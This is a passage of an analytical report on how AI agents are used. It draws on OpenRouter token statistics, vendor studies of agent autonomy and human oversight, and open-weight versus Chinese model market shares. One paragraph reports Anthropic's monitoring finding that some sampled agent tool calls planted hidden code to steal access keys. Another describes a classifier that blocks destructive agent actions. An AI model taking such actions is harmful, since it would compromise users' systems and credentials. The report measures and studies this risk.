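| January 2025 | 2.23 | 0.01 | 2.22 | 0.3% |
| April 2025 | 8.29 | 0.60 | 7.69 | 7.2% |
| May 2025 | 9.86 | 1.51 | 8.35 | 15.4% |
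| June 2025 | 9.68 | 0.82 | 8.86 | 8.5% |
| September 2025 | 21.42 | 1.82 | 19.60 | 8.5% |
| November 2025 | 26.56 | 3.15 | 23.41 | 11.8% |
| December 2025 | 26.01 | 5.60 | 20.41 | 21.5% |
| February 2026 | 47.91 | 21.47 | 26.44 | 44.8% |
| April 2026 | 91.23 | 49.19 | 42.04 | 53.9% |
| June 2026 | 188.34 | 120.16 | 68.18 | 63.8% |
| September 2026 (27 days) | 483.26 | 371.10 | 112.16 | 76.8% |

The first figure is probably too low, because the data contain no agentic tokens before 18 January 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues also report that a few models, mainly GPT-4o mini and two generations of Claude, handled most of the early requests that involved tools.

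The paper doesn't explain the jump to 15.4% in May 2025. It was probably a temporary addition of 0.8 trillion tokens of agent traffic rather than existing traffic that OpenRouter relabeled for a month, since tokens outside the agentic count rose steadily from April to June. One or two very large customers could have caused the jump, because a few accounts dominate the totals. The paper describes the agentic share as stable before the autumn of 2025, but that description starts in June and leaves out the spike.

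The paper uses the release of Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025 as a turning point for estimating effects on hiring. Agents' share of traffic rose every month afterwards, but it had reached only 11.8% by November, and most of the acceleration came between December and February. Claude Code's own traffic also bypasses OpenRouter unless a user sets it up otherwise. The release may have encouraged people to use other agents, but it is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

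Part of the increase may be existing agent use that was previously counted as other tokens. Between November and December 2025, agentic tokens rose by about 2.4 trillion and other tokens fell by 3 trillion. Users may have replaced ordinary requests with agents, but the same pattern would appear if existing agents switched from commands in ordinary text to formal tool calls. Monthly totals can't distinguish the two. Such a shift can explain only a small part of the later growth, because agentic tokens rose to more than 60 times their December level.

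Tokens not counted as agentic also grew nearly sixfold from September 2025 to September 2026, from about 20 trillion to 112 trillion a month. Their share of the total fell because agentic tokens grew about 200-fold.

Some of those 112 trillion tokens must be the last steps of agents' jobs. If every agent were like the one in the bug-fixing example, final steps would account for about 34 trillion of them. Agents' share would then be about 84%, and ordinary use would have grown about fourfold. However, some tool calls only put an answer into a fixed format, and counting these as agent traffic makes agents' share look too high. Nobody has published an estimate of how common they are.

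Agents account for a smaller share of spending than of tokens. Borri and colleagues found that agents' share of spending rose more slowly than their share of tokens up to April 2026, as the price customers paid per agentic token fell. They attribute this to caching and to customers moving agent work onto cheaper models.

### From tokens to requests

Agents make up a much smaller share of requests than of tokens, because they reread their history at every step, which makes their requests long. Labels from OpenRouter's newest classifier, which cover about 0.1% of requests from 14 June to 11 October 2026, make it possible to calculate the difference.

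The earlier conversion for programming also works with several types of task. Dividing each type's share of tokens by its average tokens per request gives its relative number of requests. Agent tasks had 33.3% of tokens and averaged 48,282 tokens per request, so their figure is 33.3 / 48.282, or 0.69. The same calculation gives 0.54 for coding, 0.94 for data tasks and 2.86 for everything else, or about 5.04 in total. Agent tasks therefore made up 0.69 / 5.04, or 13.7%, of requests, which matches the paper's own count.

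| Type of task | Tokens per request | Share of tokens | Share of requests | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 48,282 | 33.3% | 13.7% | 29.4% |
| Coding | 61,007 | 33.2% | 10.8% | 27.1% |
| Data extraction and transformation | 6,783 | 6.4% | 18.8% | 9.2% |
| Everything else | 9,477 | 27.1% | 56.7% | 34.4% |

Agent and coding tasks together had two-thirds of the tokens but only about a quarter of the requests. (The paper's text gives 9,477 tokens as the average for all remaining tasks, but that figure leaves out data tasks. With them, the average is about 8,800.)

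The labels also give a lower estimate of agentic use than tool calls do. From July to late September 2026, responses that ended in tool calls accounted for about 73% of all tokens. Over roughly the same period, the agent label covered 33%, and the agent and coding labels together covered 67%, so some requests that ended in tool calls must have carried other labels. These probably included security audits and DevOps work (running and maintaining software systems), which fell under "everything else" and averaged about 47,000 and 70,000 tokens per request, respectively.

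The paper doesn't give the share of requests that ended in a tool call, but the average request lengths limit what it could be. Sampled requests averaged 19,838 tokens. If requests that ended in a tool call were as long as agent tasks, they made up about 30% of all requests. They could have been a majority only if they averaged less than about 29,000 tokens, which is well below the average for either agent or coding tasks.

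Much of the traffic that isn't agentic is still automated, but it takes one step at a time. Classification and tagging made up 26.5% of requests, and data extraction another 14.2%. A shop that sorts 10,000 product reviews into positive and negative sends 10,000 classification requests, and no person types any of them. Roleplay, conversational replies and question answering together made up only 14.5%.

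Agents make up an even smaller share of the jobs people start. If every agent or coding job took 20 requests and every other job took one, agent and coding jobs would be less than 2% of all jobs. The figure of 20 is only an example, and OpenRouter doesn't publish a count of jobs.

### How long agents work on their own

OpenRouter sees separate requests, while the company behind an agent can follow whole sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses session data to measure how long Claude Code works on a user's message before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

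The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. Only the longest turns changed much. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it fell because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and because people returned to narrower work tasks after the holidays.

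Run length rose smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as evidence that models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. That seems reasonable for a product where people needed time to build trust, but run length is an awkward measure of autonomy because it can fall as agents become more capable. A better model may finish the same job sooner, and an agent that splits work among several helpers will also take less time.

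Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, has compared its agent, Computer, with its Search product. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) examines sessions in the two products that began with nearly identical queries. Computer worked by itself for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search. The researchers estimate that the agent cut the time needed to finish a task from 269 minutes to 36.

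Matching on the first query is a good way to compare similar tasks, but people choose the product themselves. Someone who types "compare electric vans" into Search may want a quick answer, while someone who types it into Computer may want a full report. The 269 minutes is an estimate of how long the whole task would take a person using only Search, and some Search users probably never meant to do all of it. The gap in working time is more reliable than the estimated saving.

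Johnston and colleagues added up the length of all the Codex turns each person started in a day. They left out automated batch jobs and gaps of more than 30 minutes, when the agent was usually waiting for its user. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee's total was 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, the equivalent of three agents working around the clock.

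| Study | What it times | Typical | Heaviest users or longest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One turn in Claude Code | 45 seconds | More than 45 minutes (one turn in 1,000) |
| Yang and colleagues | Agent's work in one session | 26 minutes | – |
| Johnston and colleagues | All Codex turns in an OpenAI employee's day | 2.5 hours | 71 hours (top 1% of employees) |

These figures are closer than they look, because many short runs can add up to a long total. An employee who started 200 turns of 45 seconds each would also reach 2.5 hours. So a person with several hours of agent time a day may still be giving instructions every few minutes.

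Most Codex users outside OpenAI did not run several agents at once. In the week before 11 June, 63.9% of users on individual plans and 67.4% of those on business plans never had two agents working at the same time. At OpenAI, only 10.7% of users never did, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point. OpenAI's staff know the product unusually well and face no limits on use, so their usage is a poor guide to how other companies use agents today.

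### How large a job people give an agent

Johnston and colleagues also estimated how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. They used a classifier on a 0.1% sample of individual users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. The share of these users who sent at least one request that would take a person an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026. The share who sent at least one that would take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

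The share of people who sent at least one large request can rise simply because people send more requests. Suppose eight-hour jobs stay at 1% of requests. Someone who sends ten requests a month has about a 10% chance of including one, and someone who sends 30 has a 26% chance. Use would have to become much heavier to explain a rise from 2.1% to 25.6% on its own, so people probably did hand over larger jobs. But the size of individual requests may have grown much less than the headline figures suggest.

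Data from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, are useful because they count what people typed. In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi summarises his study with the economist Suproteem Sarkar of developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. Weekly messages per user rose by 44%. Messages about complex work rose by 68%, mostly in the last six weeks, while messages about simple work rose by 22%. Developers first used better models to do more of the same kind of work, then moved on to harder tasks four to six weeks later.

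Over the same months, agentic tokens on OpenRouter grew about 40-fold. The two services have different customers, and the OpenRouter figure is a total while the other is an average per user. Still, the contrast suggests that most of the growth in agent traffic came from new users, new software and longer jobs, rather than from existing users sending more instructions.

In Sarkar's earlier study of Cursor, nearly two-thirds of developers' first messages to the agent asked it to write code, according to LeadDev, a trade publication. Others asked it to explain errors or draw up a plan. Plushcap's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a third-party summary, reports that organisations merged 39% more pull requests (proposed code changes) once they had the agent. Developers with more experience accepted more of its code. A count of pull requests doesn't measure how much of the work the agent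 did, or whether each change was as large or useful as before.

A small group of customers also accounts for most of the agent traffic at Cursor. Cursor reports that its most engaged 10% of users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens over a recent four-week period. In the most engaged group of all, 86.6% of users had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile.

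### How often people step in, and what agents do

Claude Code's default settings in early 2026 required the user to approve each action. Users could switch this off, and Anthropic found that they did so more often with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the figure was above 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners check each step beforehand, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong. That fits the figures, but the rise could also mean that experienced users attempt harder jobs, which need more correction. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being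 slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of the stops Anthropic analysed, and asked for approval or confirmation before acting in only 11%.

The approval figures are now out of date. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Claude Code on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans no longer asks the user to approve each tool call by default. It passes the call to a classifier that is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The share of sessions without manual approval has presumably risen a great deal since the study, mainly because of the new default rather than growing trust among users.

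To study agents that other companies build, Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had Claude assess each one in context. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

| Claude's assessment | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| Agent appears to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
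| A person appears to be involved in some way | 73% |
| Action appears irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |

The 73% is an upper limit on human involvement. Anthropic checked the labels and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but sometimes reported a person where there was none. It can make this mistake when software moderates or analyses a message that someone wrote earlier. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex.

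The sample is made up of individual actions, so an agent that makes 200 tool calls is 200 times as likely to appear as one that makes a single call, and long coding jobs dominate. Anthropic can't link API calls into sessions. This matters most for the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible, because the share of jobs that include one is unknown. If irreversible actions were spread at random, a job with 20 tool calls would have a 15% chance of including at least one, and a job with 100 calls would have a 55% chance. They probably cluster in agents that send messages or make payments, so most coding jobs would have none and some other agents would have many.

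Claude also rated each action's risk from 1 to 10, and the great majority scored low. Planting hidden code to steal access keys (6.0) and retrieving patients' medical records (4.4) were among the groups of actions with the highest average risk. Anthropic believes many of the most alarming cases were safety tests, but it couldn't distinguish tests from real use. It also couldn't tell whether the trades Claude ordered took place.

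### Whether agents are now the normal way to use AI

Only about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens in November 2025 came from responses that ended in a tool call, and the share of requests was probably lower. That doesn't support the claim Aubakirova and colleagues made in December 2025 that agentic inference was "the new default" and the median request was part of an "agent-like loop". They also cited longer prompts and the popularity of reasoning models, which by then accounted for more than half of all tokens. Neither establishes that agents sent the requests, because a person can give a reasoning model a single maths problem or ask for a summary of one long contract.

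The claim has since become true of tokens on OpenRouter. By September 2026, more than three-quarters of them met the tool-call test, far too many to be explained by occasional web searches. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, and Zhang and colleagues found that coding agents and general-purpose agents dominate its largest applications. Even on OpenRouter, the typical request is probably still not part of an agent's work.

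In mid-2026, it was far from normal for people to use agents. Johnston and colleagues looked at everyone who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days.

| Group | Share of users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual plans | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Business plans | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI employees | Nearly all | 99.8% |

On individual plans, fewer than 1% of users used Codex, but it produced about a sixth of the output. The average Codex user therefore generated at least 20 times as much text with it as the average ChatGPT user generated in ChatGPT. On business plans, usage was similarly uneven within professions. Codex produced 88.3% of engineers' total output tokens, but its share of the average engineer's output was 26.8%, because many engineers hadn't used it. Among legal staff, the two figures were 17.6% and 1.9%.

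These numbers are from June. Codex's weekly users had grown more than fivefold between January and the start of that month, but another fivefold rise would still leave it with less than 5% of individual users if the total stayed the same. Some of the rest may use other companies' agents, and OpenAI can't see that use.

Much less is known about agents inside ordinary consumer apps. The 21.9% of ChatGPT turns that used a tool include both single web searches and longer jobs, and OpenAI hasn't published the split. Perplexity's first study of agents, *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025), covers hundreds of millions of interactions with a consumer product, the assistant in its Comet browser. According to the research firm EMARKETER, productivity, learning and research made up 57% of requests to the agent, media and entertainment 16%, and shopping 10%. People who install a new AI browser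 are unlikely to be typical consumers, and the breakdown covers only requests made to the agent. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for agents, notes that research on agent use has focused on American platforms, with limited evidence from Chinese ones.

Agents could already process most of the tokens even in services where hardly anyone uses them. OpenAI's figures for individual plans count only output, not the text that agents reread. If Codex processed about five times as many tokens as ChatGPT for each token of output, it would account for half of all tokens processed on those plans, even though fewer than 1% of users use it.

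## How much of the traffic goes to open-weight models

Open-weight models processed about 69% of OpenRouter's tokens between mid-June and mid-October 2026, up from about a third in late 2025, but accounted for only about a quarter of the spending. Their growth overlaps with the rise of Chinese AI and with developers' loss of control over their models, but a figure for one trend doesn't measure another. News reports often treat the growth of open-weight models as the same thing as the rise of Chinese AI, or as a sign that developers are losing control.

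### Open-weight, Chinese and independently run models

Aubakirova and colleagues class a model as open if its weights are public, regardless of who runs it, and as Chinese if an organisation in China, Taiwan or Hong Kong developed it. Many models are only one of the two. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, but Borri and colleagues list its Qwen 2.5-Max as closed. Meta, OpenAI and Google have all released open-weight models with enough traffic to appear in Aubakirova's ranking.

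In the year to November 2025, Chinese open-weight models averaged 13.0% of weekly tokens, open-weight models from elsewhere 13.7%, and closed models from outside China about 70%. The remaining 3% or so presumably went to closed Chinese models.

Who controls a model depends on where it runs. If a customer uses a DeepSeek model on DeepSeek's own servers, DeepSeek can block the customer or change the model, just as Anthropic can with Claude. If another company hosts the same model, the host can do these things but DeepSeek can't.

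| Use | Open-weight | Chinese | Outside the developer's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-Max through Alibaba's API | No | Yes | No |
| A DeepSeek model on DeepSeek's servers | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same model on an American host's servers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An OpenAI open-weight model on a bank's own machines | Yes | No | Yes |

The open-weight share is an upper limit on how much of OpenRouter's traffic runs outside model developers' control. The true share could be much lower, because the published figures don't separate out the open-weight requests that went to the model developer's own servers.

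### How the open-weight share has changed

The table shows open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's traffic. The single-week figures come from Borri's licensed records, the late-2025 figure from Aubakirova and colleagues, and the latest figure from *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*.

| Period | Tokens | Requests | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 1 January 2024 | 84.4% | 90.6% | 48.1% |
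| Late 2025 | About a third | – | – |
| Week of 13 April 2026 | 48.4% | 45.2% | 15.3% |
| 14 June to 11 October 2026 | 69.4% | – | 24.5% |

Aubakirova and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that open-weight use had reached an "equilibrium" at roughly 30% of tokens. Less than five months later, the share was above 48%. This growth partly reversed an earlier decline, since open-weight models had most of the traffic at the start of 2024. That early figure is less reliable because OpenRouter was tiny then.

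The April and summer figures aren't perfectly comparable because Borri and colleagues leave out models they couldn't classify, while the summer total includes unclassified models. Without those models, the summer share would be about 72%.

In April, open-weight requests were only about 14% longer than closed ones, so the open-weight share of traffic is similar whether it is measured in tokens or requests. For agents, that choice makes a huge difference. Measuring in dollars instead of tokens changes the open-weight share a great deal.

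Closed models lost share while their traffic grew. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that the use of closed models kept rising after DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025. On OpenRouter, closed models processed an estimated total of about 47 trillion tokens in April 2026 and about 103 trillion in August. These estimates assume that their mid-April share held for the whole month and that their August share matched their summer average.

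### What an open-weight token costs

The shares of tokens and dollars are enough to compare average prices:

relative price = (open share of dollars / open share of tokens) / (closed share of dollars / closed share of tokens)

In the April week, closed models accounted for 51.6% of tokens and 84.7% of spending, so an open-weight token cost on average about a fifth as much as a closed one ((15.3 / 48.4) / (84.7 / 51.6) = 0.19). Over the summer, closed models accounted for 27.1% of tokens and 74.4% of spending, which brings the ratio down to 0.13, or about an eighth.

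In each of the broad task groups in the summer data (agent tasks, coding, data tasks and everything else), an open-weight token cost between a ninth and a seventh as much as a closed one. The price gap therefore isn't a result of people using the two kinds of model for different work.

Cheaper tokens don't reduce the cost of a task proportionally when a model needs more of them to finish it. *4DCodeBench* (2026), a test in which agents write code to recreate moving scenes, recorded 3,600 runs by 18 models. Open-weight models used an average of 39.6 million tokens per task, compared with 11.8 million for closed models, but still cost less, at an average of $2.01 per task.

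If open-weight models used 3.4 times as many tokens per task on OpenRouter too, their 69% of tokens would represent only about 43% of tasks, and the average task on an open-weight model would cost a little under half as much as on a closed one. A single demanding benchmark can't establish the ratio for ordinary work, and a few models can skew it. For example, one Qwen model averaged 752 steps per task but finished eleventh. Even so, the token share probably overstates open-weight models' share of the work.

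Some open-weight models are expensive to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, ranked third on a widely used index of model ability. Taboga reports that running all the index's tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, 29% less than the $3,443 it cost with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests cost $712 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that scored lower, and $640 with Grok 4.5, a closed model.

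### The rise of Chinese models in 2026

CLSA, a brokerage owned by China's CITIC Securities, has published estimates of token use and spending on OpenRouter. The figures below come from a newswire summary, Eastmoney's *中国大模型狂揽Token消耗量65% 机构解读反超美国原因* (2026).

| | January 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, tokens | 22% | 65% |
| US models, tokens | 65% | 31% |
| Chinese models, dollars | 6% | 30% |
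| US models, dollars | 94% | 70% |

CLSA reports that tokens on Chinese models grew 67-fold over the year to date. This is plausible, because applying the shares it reports to OpenRouter's total volume gives a 62-fold rise, from about 1.5 trillion tokens a week in January to 95 trillion at the end of September. The shares also imply that tokens on Chinese models cost about a fifth as much as those on American models in both months, which matches CLSA's estimate of an 80% discount.

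CLSA puts open-weight models at 29% of OpenRouter's revenue, almost the same as the share for Chinese models. Each group includes some models that the other doesn't.

Caching makes the gap between share of tokens and share of spending especially large for DeepSeek. Yicai Global reported in September that about 90% of the traffic on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was cached tokens, which cost roughly 0.6 cents per million. In the week of 5 to 11 October, the model processed 41 trillion tokens. If the price and the cached share had not changed, about 37 trillion of those tokens were cached and cost customers roughly $220,000 in total. That would be more than a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens that week but less than 1% of customer spending on the platform, which CLSA estimates at over $1.5 billion a year.

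Estimates of Chinese models' share in early 2026 disagree. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), a story in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites the broadcaster CNBC as reporting a share of only 6% to 13% in February. *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a chart note on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, puts the share at about 58% in July, triple its mid-January level. That implies about 19% in January, close to CLSA's figure. The note attributes the 58% to American companies' traffic but then discusses shares that seem to cover all customers, so it's weak evidence about American companies in particular.

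At the other extreme, *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models passed 50% of tokens in early 2026. In Borri's records, all open-weight models together accounted for 48.4% in mid-April, so the 50% figure must describe either an unusual week or a narrower set of models.

### What the weekly press totals count

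Chinese media report weekly totals for each country, and the gap between Chinese and US models looks much wider in these totals than in CLSA's estimates. For 5 to 11 October, Chu reports 86.74 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 18.97 trillion for US models, out of 172 trillion. The remaining 66 trillion tokens, or 39% of the total, are not attributed to any country. Developers elsewhere can't plausibly account for all of these, because CLSA's Chinese and American shares for September add up to 96%.

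The gap apparently exists because only the top nine models are counted by country, while the world total also includes the models below them. The top five models were all Chinese and processed 81.82 trillion tokens, which leaves 4.92 trillion of the Chinese total. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked eighth with 5.02 trillion, so the remainder fits one Chinese model in ninth place. The models in sixth, seventh and eighth place would then make up the whole US total.

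A later Yicai Global story supports this. It reports that the top nine models in the week to 22 November were six Chinese models, with 111.16 trillion tokens between them, and three US models, with 19.21 trillion.

A country's total can therefore jump when a model enters the top nine. In the October week, the Chinese total reportedly rose by 51% while OpenRouter's overall traffic rose by only 3.6%. Both figures can be true only if traffic outside the two national totals fell by about 26 trillion tokens. It's far more likely that a model moved up the ranking and its tokens began to count as Chinese than that usage actually dropped that much.

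The totals still show that Chinese models had at least 53% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week to 22 November, and US models at least 9%. Tokens from models outside the top nine seem to be more evenly split between the two countries. For 7 to 13 September, Yicai Global reported 61.2 trillion Chinese and 21.8 trillion US tokens out of 127 trillion. If CLSA's September shares applied that week, about 21 trillion of the uncounted tokens were Chinese and 18 trillion American. Chinese models would still lead, but by about two to one instead of the nearly six to one in the November headline figures.

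### Why downloads are not use

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, publishes download counts. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there. By March 2026, people and programs had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American ones 723 million times and European ones 163 million times. Chinese models had taken the lead in summer 2025.

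Lambert and Brand also run the ATOM Project, which campaigns for more investment in open models, and evidence that the United States has fallen behind supports their campaign. But the counts are public and show the same broad shift towards China as OpenRouter's data. In January 2026, Chinese models accounted for 72.7% of tokens among the ten most used open-weight models on OpenRouter.

These figures count any request to the server that stores a model's files as a download. A bank that downloads a model once, copies it to 200 of its own servers and processes a trillion tokens a month might add only one download to the count. A programmer whose automated test fetches a small model 50 times a day adds about 1,500 downloads a month, even if the test never uses the model for anything useful.

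Small models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, also made up about three-quarters of downloads, and Alibaba's small Qwen models were especially popular. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek's much larger models lead. Meta's Llama models had been downloaded 476 million times by March 2026, but in January Meta had no measurable share of tokens among OpenRouter's ten leading open-weight models. Lambert and Brand argue that downloads correlate strongly with other measures of use. That seems true for countries, but the Llama figures show that downloads can be a very poor measure of how much a single developer's models are used.

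### Why self-hosted use is invisible

When a firm runs a model on its own machines, no outside company has a record of the requests. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI coding tools, points out that self-hosting moves the cost from metered API calls to hardware. Even complete records of API spending would therefore omit self-hosted use, and a firm's hardware purchases don't show which models it runs.

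OpenRouter's figures leave out models that companies run on their own servers. This mostly affects open-weight models, because customers generally can't download closed ones. If a company moves a DeepSeek model from a host on OpenRouter to its own servers, OpenRouter's open-weight share falls even though the company is using the same model for the same work. The figures don't show how common such moves are, and they can't be scaled up to estimate the open-weight share of worldwide use.

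Companies' own accounts could fill part of the gap, but the public hears many of them from firms with something to sell. Xiong Wei, an analyst at UBS, told Yicai Global that some leading technology companies outside China had begun to consider Chinese open-weight models for their workflows, and that the trend accelerated in May and June. UBS sells research to investors, and Xiong was describing conversations, so the remark can't be used to estimate how many companies have switched.

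### Why open-weight use grew

Price alone doesn't explain why open-weight models gained share, because they were already cheap when they were losing it. Taboga points out that anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of renting the hardware. In the first week of 2024, an open-weight token cost about a sixth as much as a closed one. Chinese models' discount relative to American ones also barely changed between January and September 2026, while their share of tokens tripled. Something else must have made buyers respond to the existing price gap.

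The growth of agents is probably part of the answer, because the same price gap saves more money when a job uses more tokens. Suppose a closed model costs $2 per million tokens and an open-weight model costs $0.25. The open-weight model saves less than a fifth of a cent on a 1,000-token question, but about a dollar on a bug fix that uses 580,000 tokens. A company that runs a thousand such bug fixes a day would save about $1,000 daily. The summer data fit this explanation, since open-weight models had 72% of the tokens in agent tasks but only 56% in classification, where requests are short.

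Open-weight models also had to become good enough for this work. Yicai Global reported in September that seven of OpenRouter's ten most used models were Chinese, but no Chinese developer was in the top five for ability. For many jobs, buyers seem to want adequate quality at a low price. *Vibe Coding* gives an older example from a programming test, in which DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 74.2% for about $1.30 and GPT-5 scored 88.0% for $29.08. A programmer with good automated tests can catch many of the cheaper model's mistakes and have it try again. Buyers appear more cautious when a mistake would reach a customer directly, and closed models still had 55% of tokens in customer support.

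OpenRouter makes it easy to switch models, and some customers do so quickly. V4.1-Flash processed about a trillion tokens within 24 hours of its release on 10 September. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was the most used model that week, with 18.2 trillion tokens. Four weeks later it had dropped out of the top five, so its weekly total must have been below 8.3 trillion.

Most customers don't switch this readily. Borri and colleagues found that 70% of accounts had used at least two providers, but only 60% had used at least two models, so some accounts must have stayed with one model while OpenRouter moved their requests between hosts. The median account sent 93% of its tokens to a single model. Among applications, only 36% used two or more models in April 2026.

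The behavior of a few very large customers could reconcile these findings. Only 35% of the top ten models by tokens were still in the top ten twelve weeks later, compared with 80% of the top ten by requests. If the heaviest users switch models most often, the token share can change sharply while the typical customer keeps using the same model. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) cites price responses among hosts of the same open-weight model as evidence that some customers shop around, but it relies on Demirer's estimates, which Borri and colleagues couldn't reproduce with more detailed data.

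People who try open-weight models are almost as likely to keep using them as people who try closed ones. Of the accounts that tried an open-weight model, 4.8% were still using it twelve weeks later, compared with 5.4% for closed models. This counts against the idea that open-weight traffic is mostly brief experimentation.

Free offers can inflate a model's token count for a few weeks, but they can't explain growth in spending. Open-weight models' share of spending rose from 15.3% in April to 24.5% over the summer. Tencent received 3.9% of OpenRouter's spending in late September, partly from its Hy4 preview, one of the most used Chinese models, so customers were paying for at least some of that model's use. A UBS survey reported by Yicai Global found that most Chinese developers had gross margins of 20% to 40%. If that is right, they generally charge more than it costs to run their models,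 although gross margins exclude research costs.

Looser content limits seem to draw users to open-weight models for a few tasks. Open-weight models had 77% of roleplay tokens over the summer and 87% of tokens in security audits, where people look for weaknesses in software. Security audits were the only kind of task in which most of the money went to open-weight models. Closed models refuse some security requests, which may drive these users away, but auditors may also want to keep their clients' code on servers they control. Roleplay and security audits made up only about 5% of all tokens combined. Without them, the open-weight share would fall from 69.4% to 68.9%.

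## How well the published samples represent all AI use

Open-weight models processed 69% of OpenRouter's tokens between June and October 2026, but OpenRouter carries only a few percent of the world's AI traffic. *Coverage* is the share of all AI use that a data source captures. Low coverage matters little if the captured use resembles the rest. If the two differ systematically, the source has *selection bias*, and its figures will be wrong for AI use as a whole even if every count is exact.

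### Why a huge sample can still mislead

Suppose a source covers a fraction *c* of all tokens. Open-weight models have a share *s* of the tokens it covers and a share *u* of the tokens it doesn't. Their share of all tokens is then

*c·s* + (1 − *c*)·*u*

and anyone who uses *s* as the worldwide figure is off by

(1 − *c*)(*s* − *u*)

The formula for the error doesn't include the number of tokens in the sample. In mid-April 2026, open-weight models had 48.4% of OpenRouter's tokens. If OpenRouter handled 2% of the world's tokens and open-weight models had 20% of the rest, their worldwide share would be 20.6%, almost 28 points below OpenRouter's figure. The error would be the same if OpenRouter and the rest of the world both had a thousand times the traffic. Nobody can draw a random sample from all the world's traffic, but one of only 1,000 tokens would usually come within 3 points of the true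 share.

Borri and colleagues contrast their 380 trillion tokens with the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies about a million conversations from one company. The difference in size matters less than it seems, because a random sample of a million conversations is enough to measure a share of Claude conversations to within about a tenth of a percentage point. Neither source is a random sample of all AI use, and more data of the same kind wouldn't fix that.

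Anthropic's user survey shows how selection can skew a sample. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users, but people chose whether to respond, and the company then dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions. About 30% of the respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. Anthropic states that the survey doesn't represent the general population. A sample ten times as large, selected the same way, would have had much the same mix of jobs.

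### OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens

The usual estimate is that OpenRouter handles 2% of the world's AI tokens. Borri and colleagues derived it by comparing OpenRouter's traffic in May 2026, about 100 trillion tokens a month, with an estimate of the world total. They started with Google, which announced that month that it was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month (Fortune, 2026). A quadrillion is a thousand trillion. After allowing for the other large providers, they estimated a world total of 5 to 7 quadrillion.

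OpenRouter recorded 120 trillion tokens of traffic in May, which would be 1.7% to 2.4% of that total. The weakest part of the estimate is the 1.8 to 3.8 quadrillion tokens allowed for OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and every Chinese company together, with no breakdown. A mistake about one big company, such as OpenAI or China's ByteDance, would directly affect OpenRouter's estimated share. If these companies processed twice the top of that range, OpenRouter's share in May was 1.1%.

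The 2% figure is also out of date. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* repeats it in November 2026, although its own table shows OpenRouter's traffic rising from 120 trillion tokens in May to 483 trillion in the first 27 days of September.

Google's API is a good benchmark for that growth because Google reports its traffic every quarter. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) defines the figure as tokens that Google's own models process "via direct API use by our customers". The table shows the Google series collected in Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026), with OpenRouter's monthly totals converted to the same unit, billions of tokens a minute.

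| Quarter | Google's first-party API | OpenRouter, last month of the quarter | OpenRouter relative to Google's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 7 | 0.5 | 7% |
| October–December 2025 | 10+ | 0.6 | 6% |
| January–March 2026 | 16 | 1.7 | 11% |
| April–June 2026 | 22 | 4.4 | 20% |
| July–September 2026 | Nearly 32 | 12.4 | 39% |

Google announces each rate a few weeks after the quarter ends, when its traffic has grown further, so the last column slightly understates OpenRouter's relative size.

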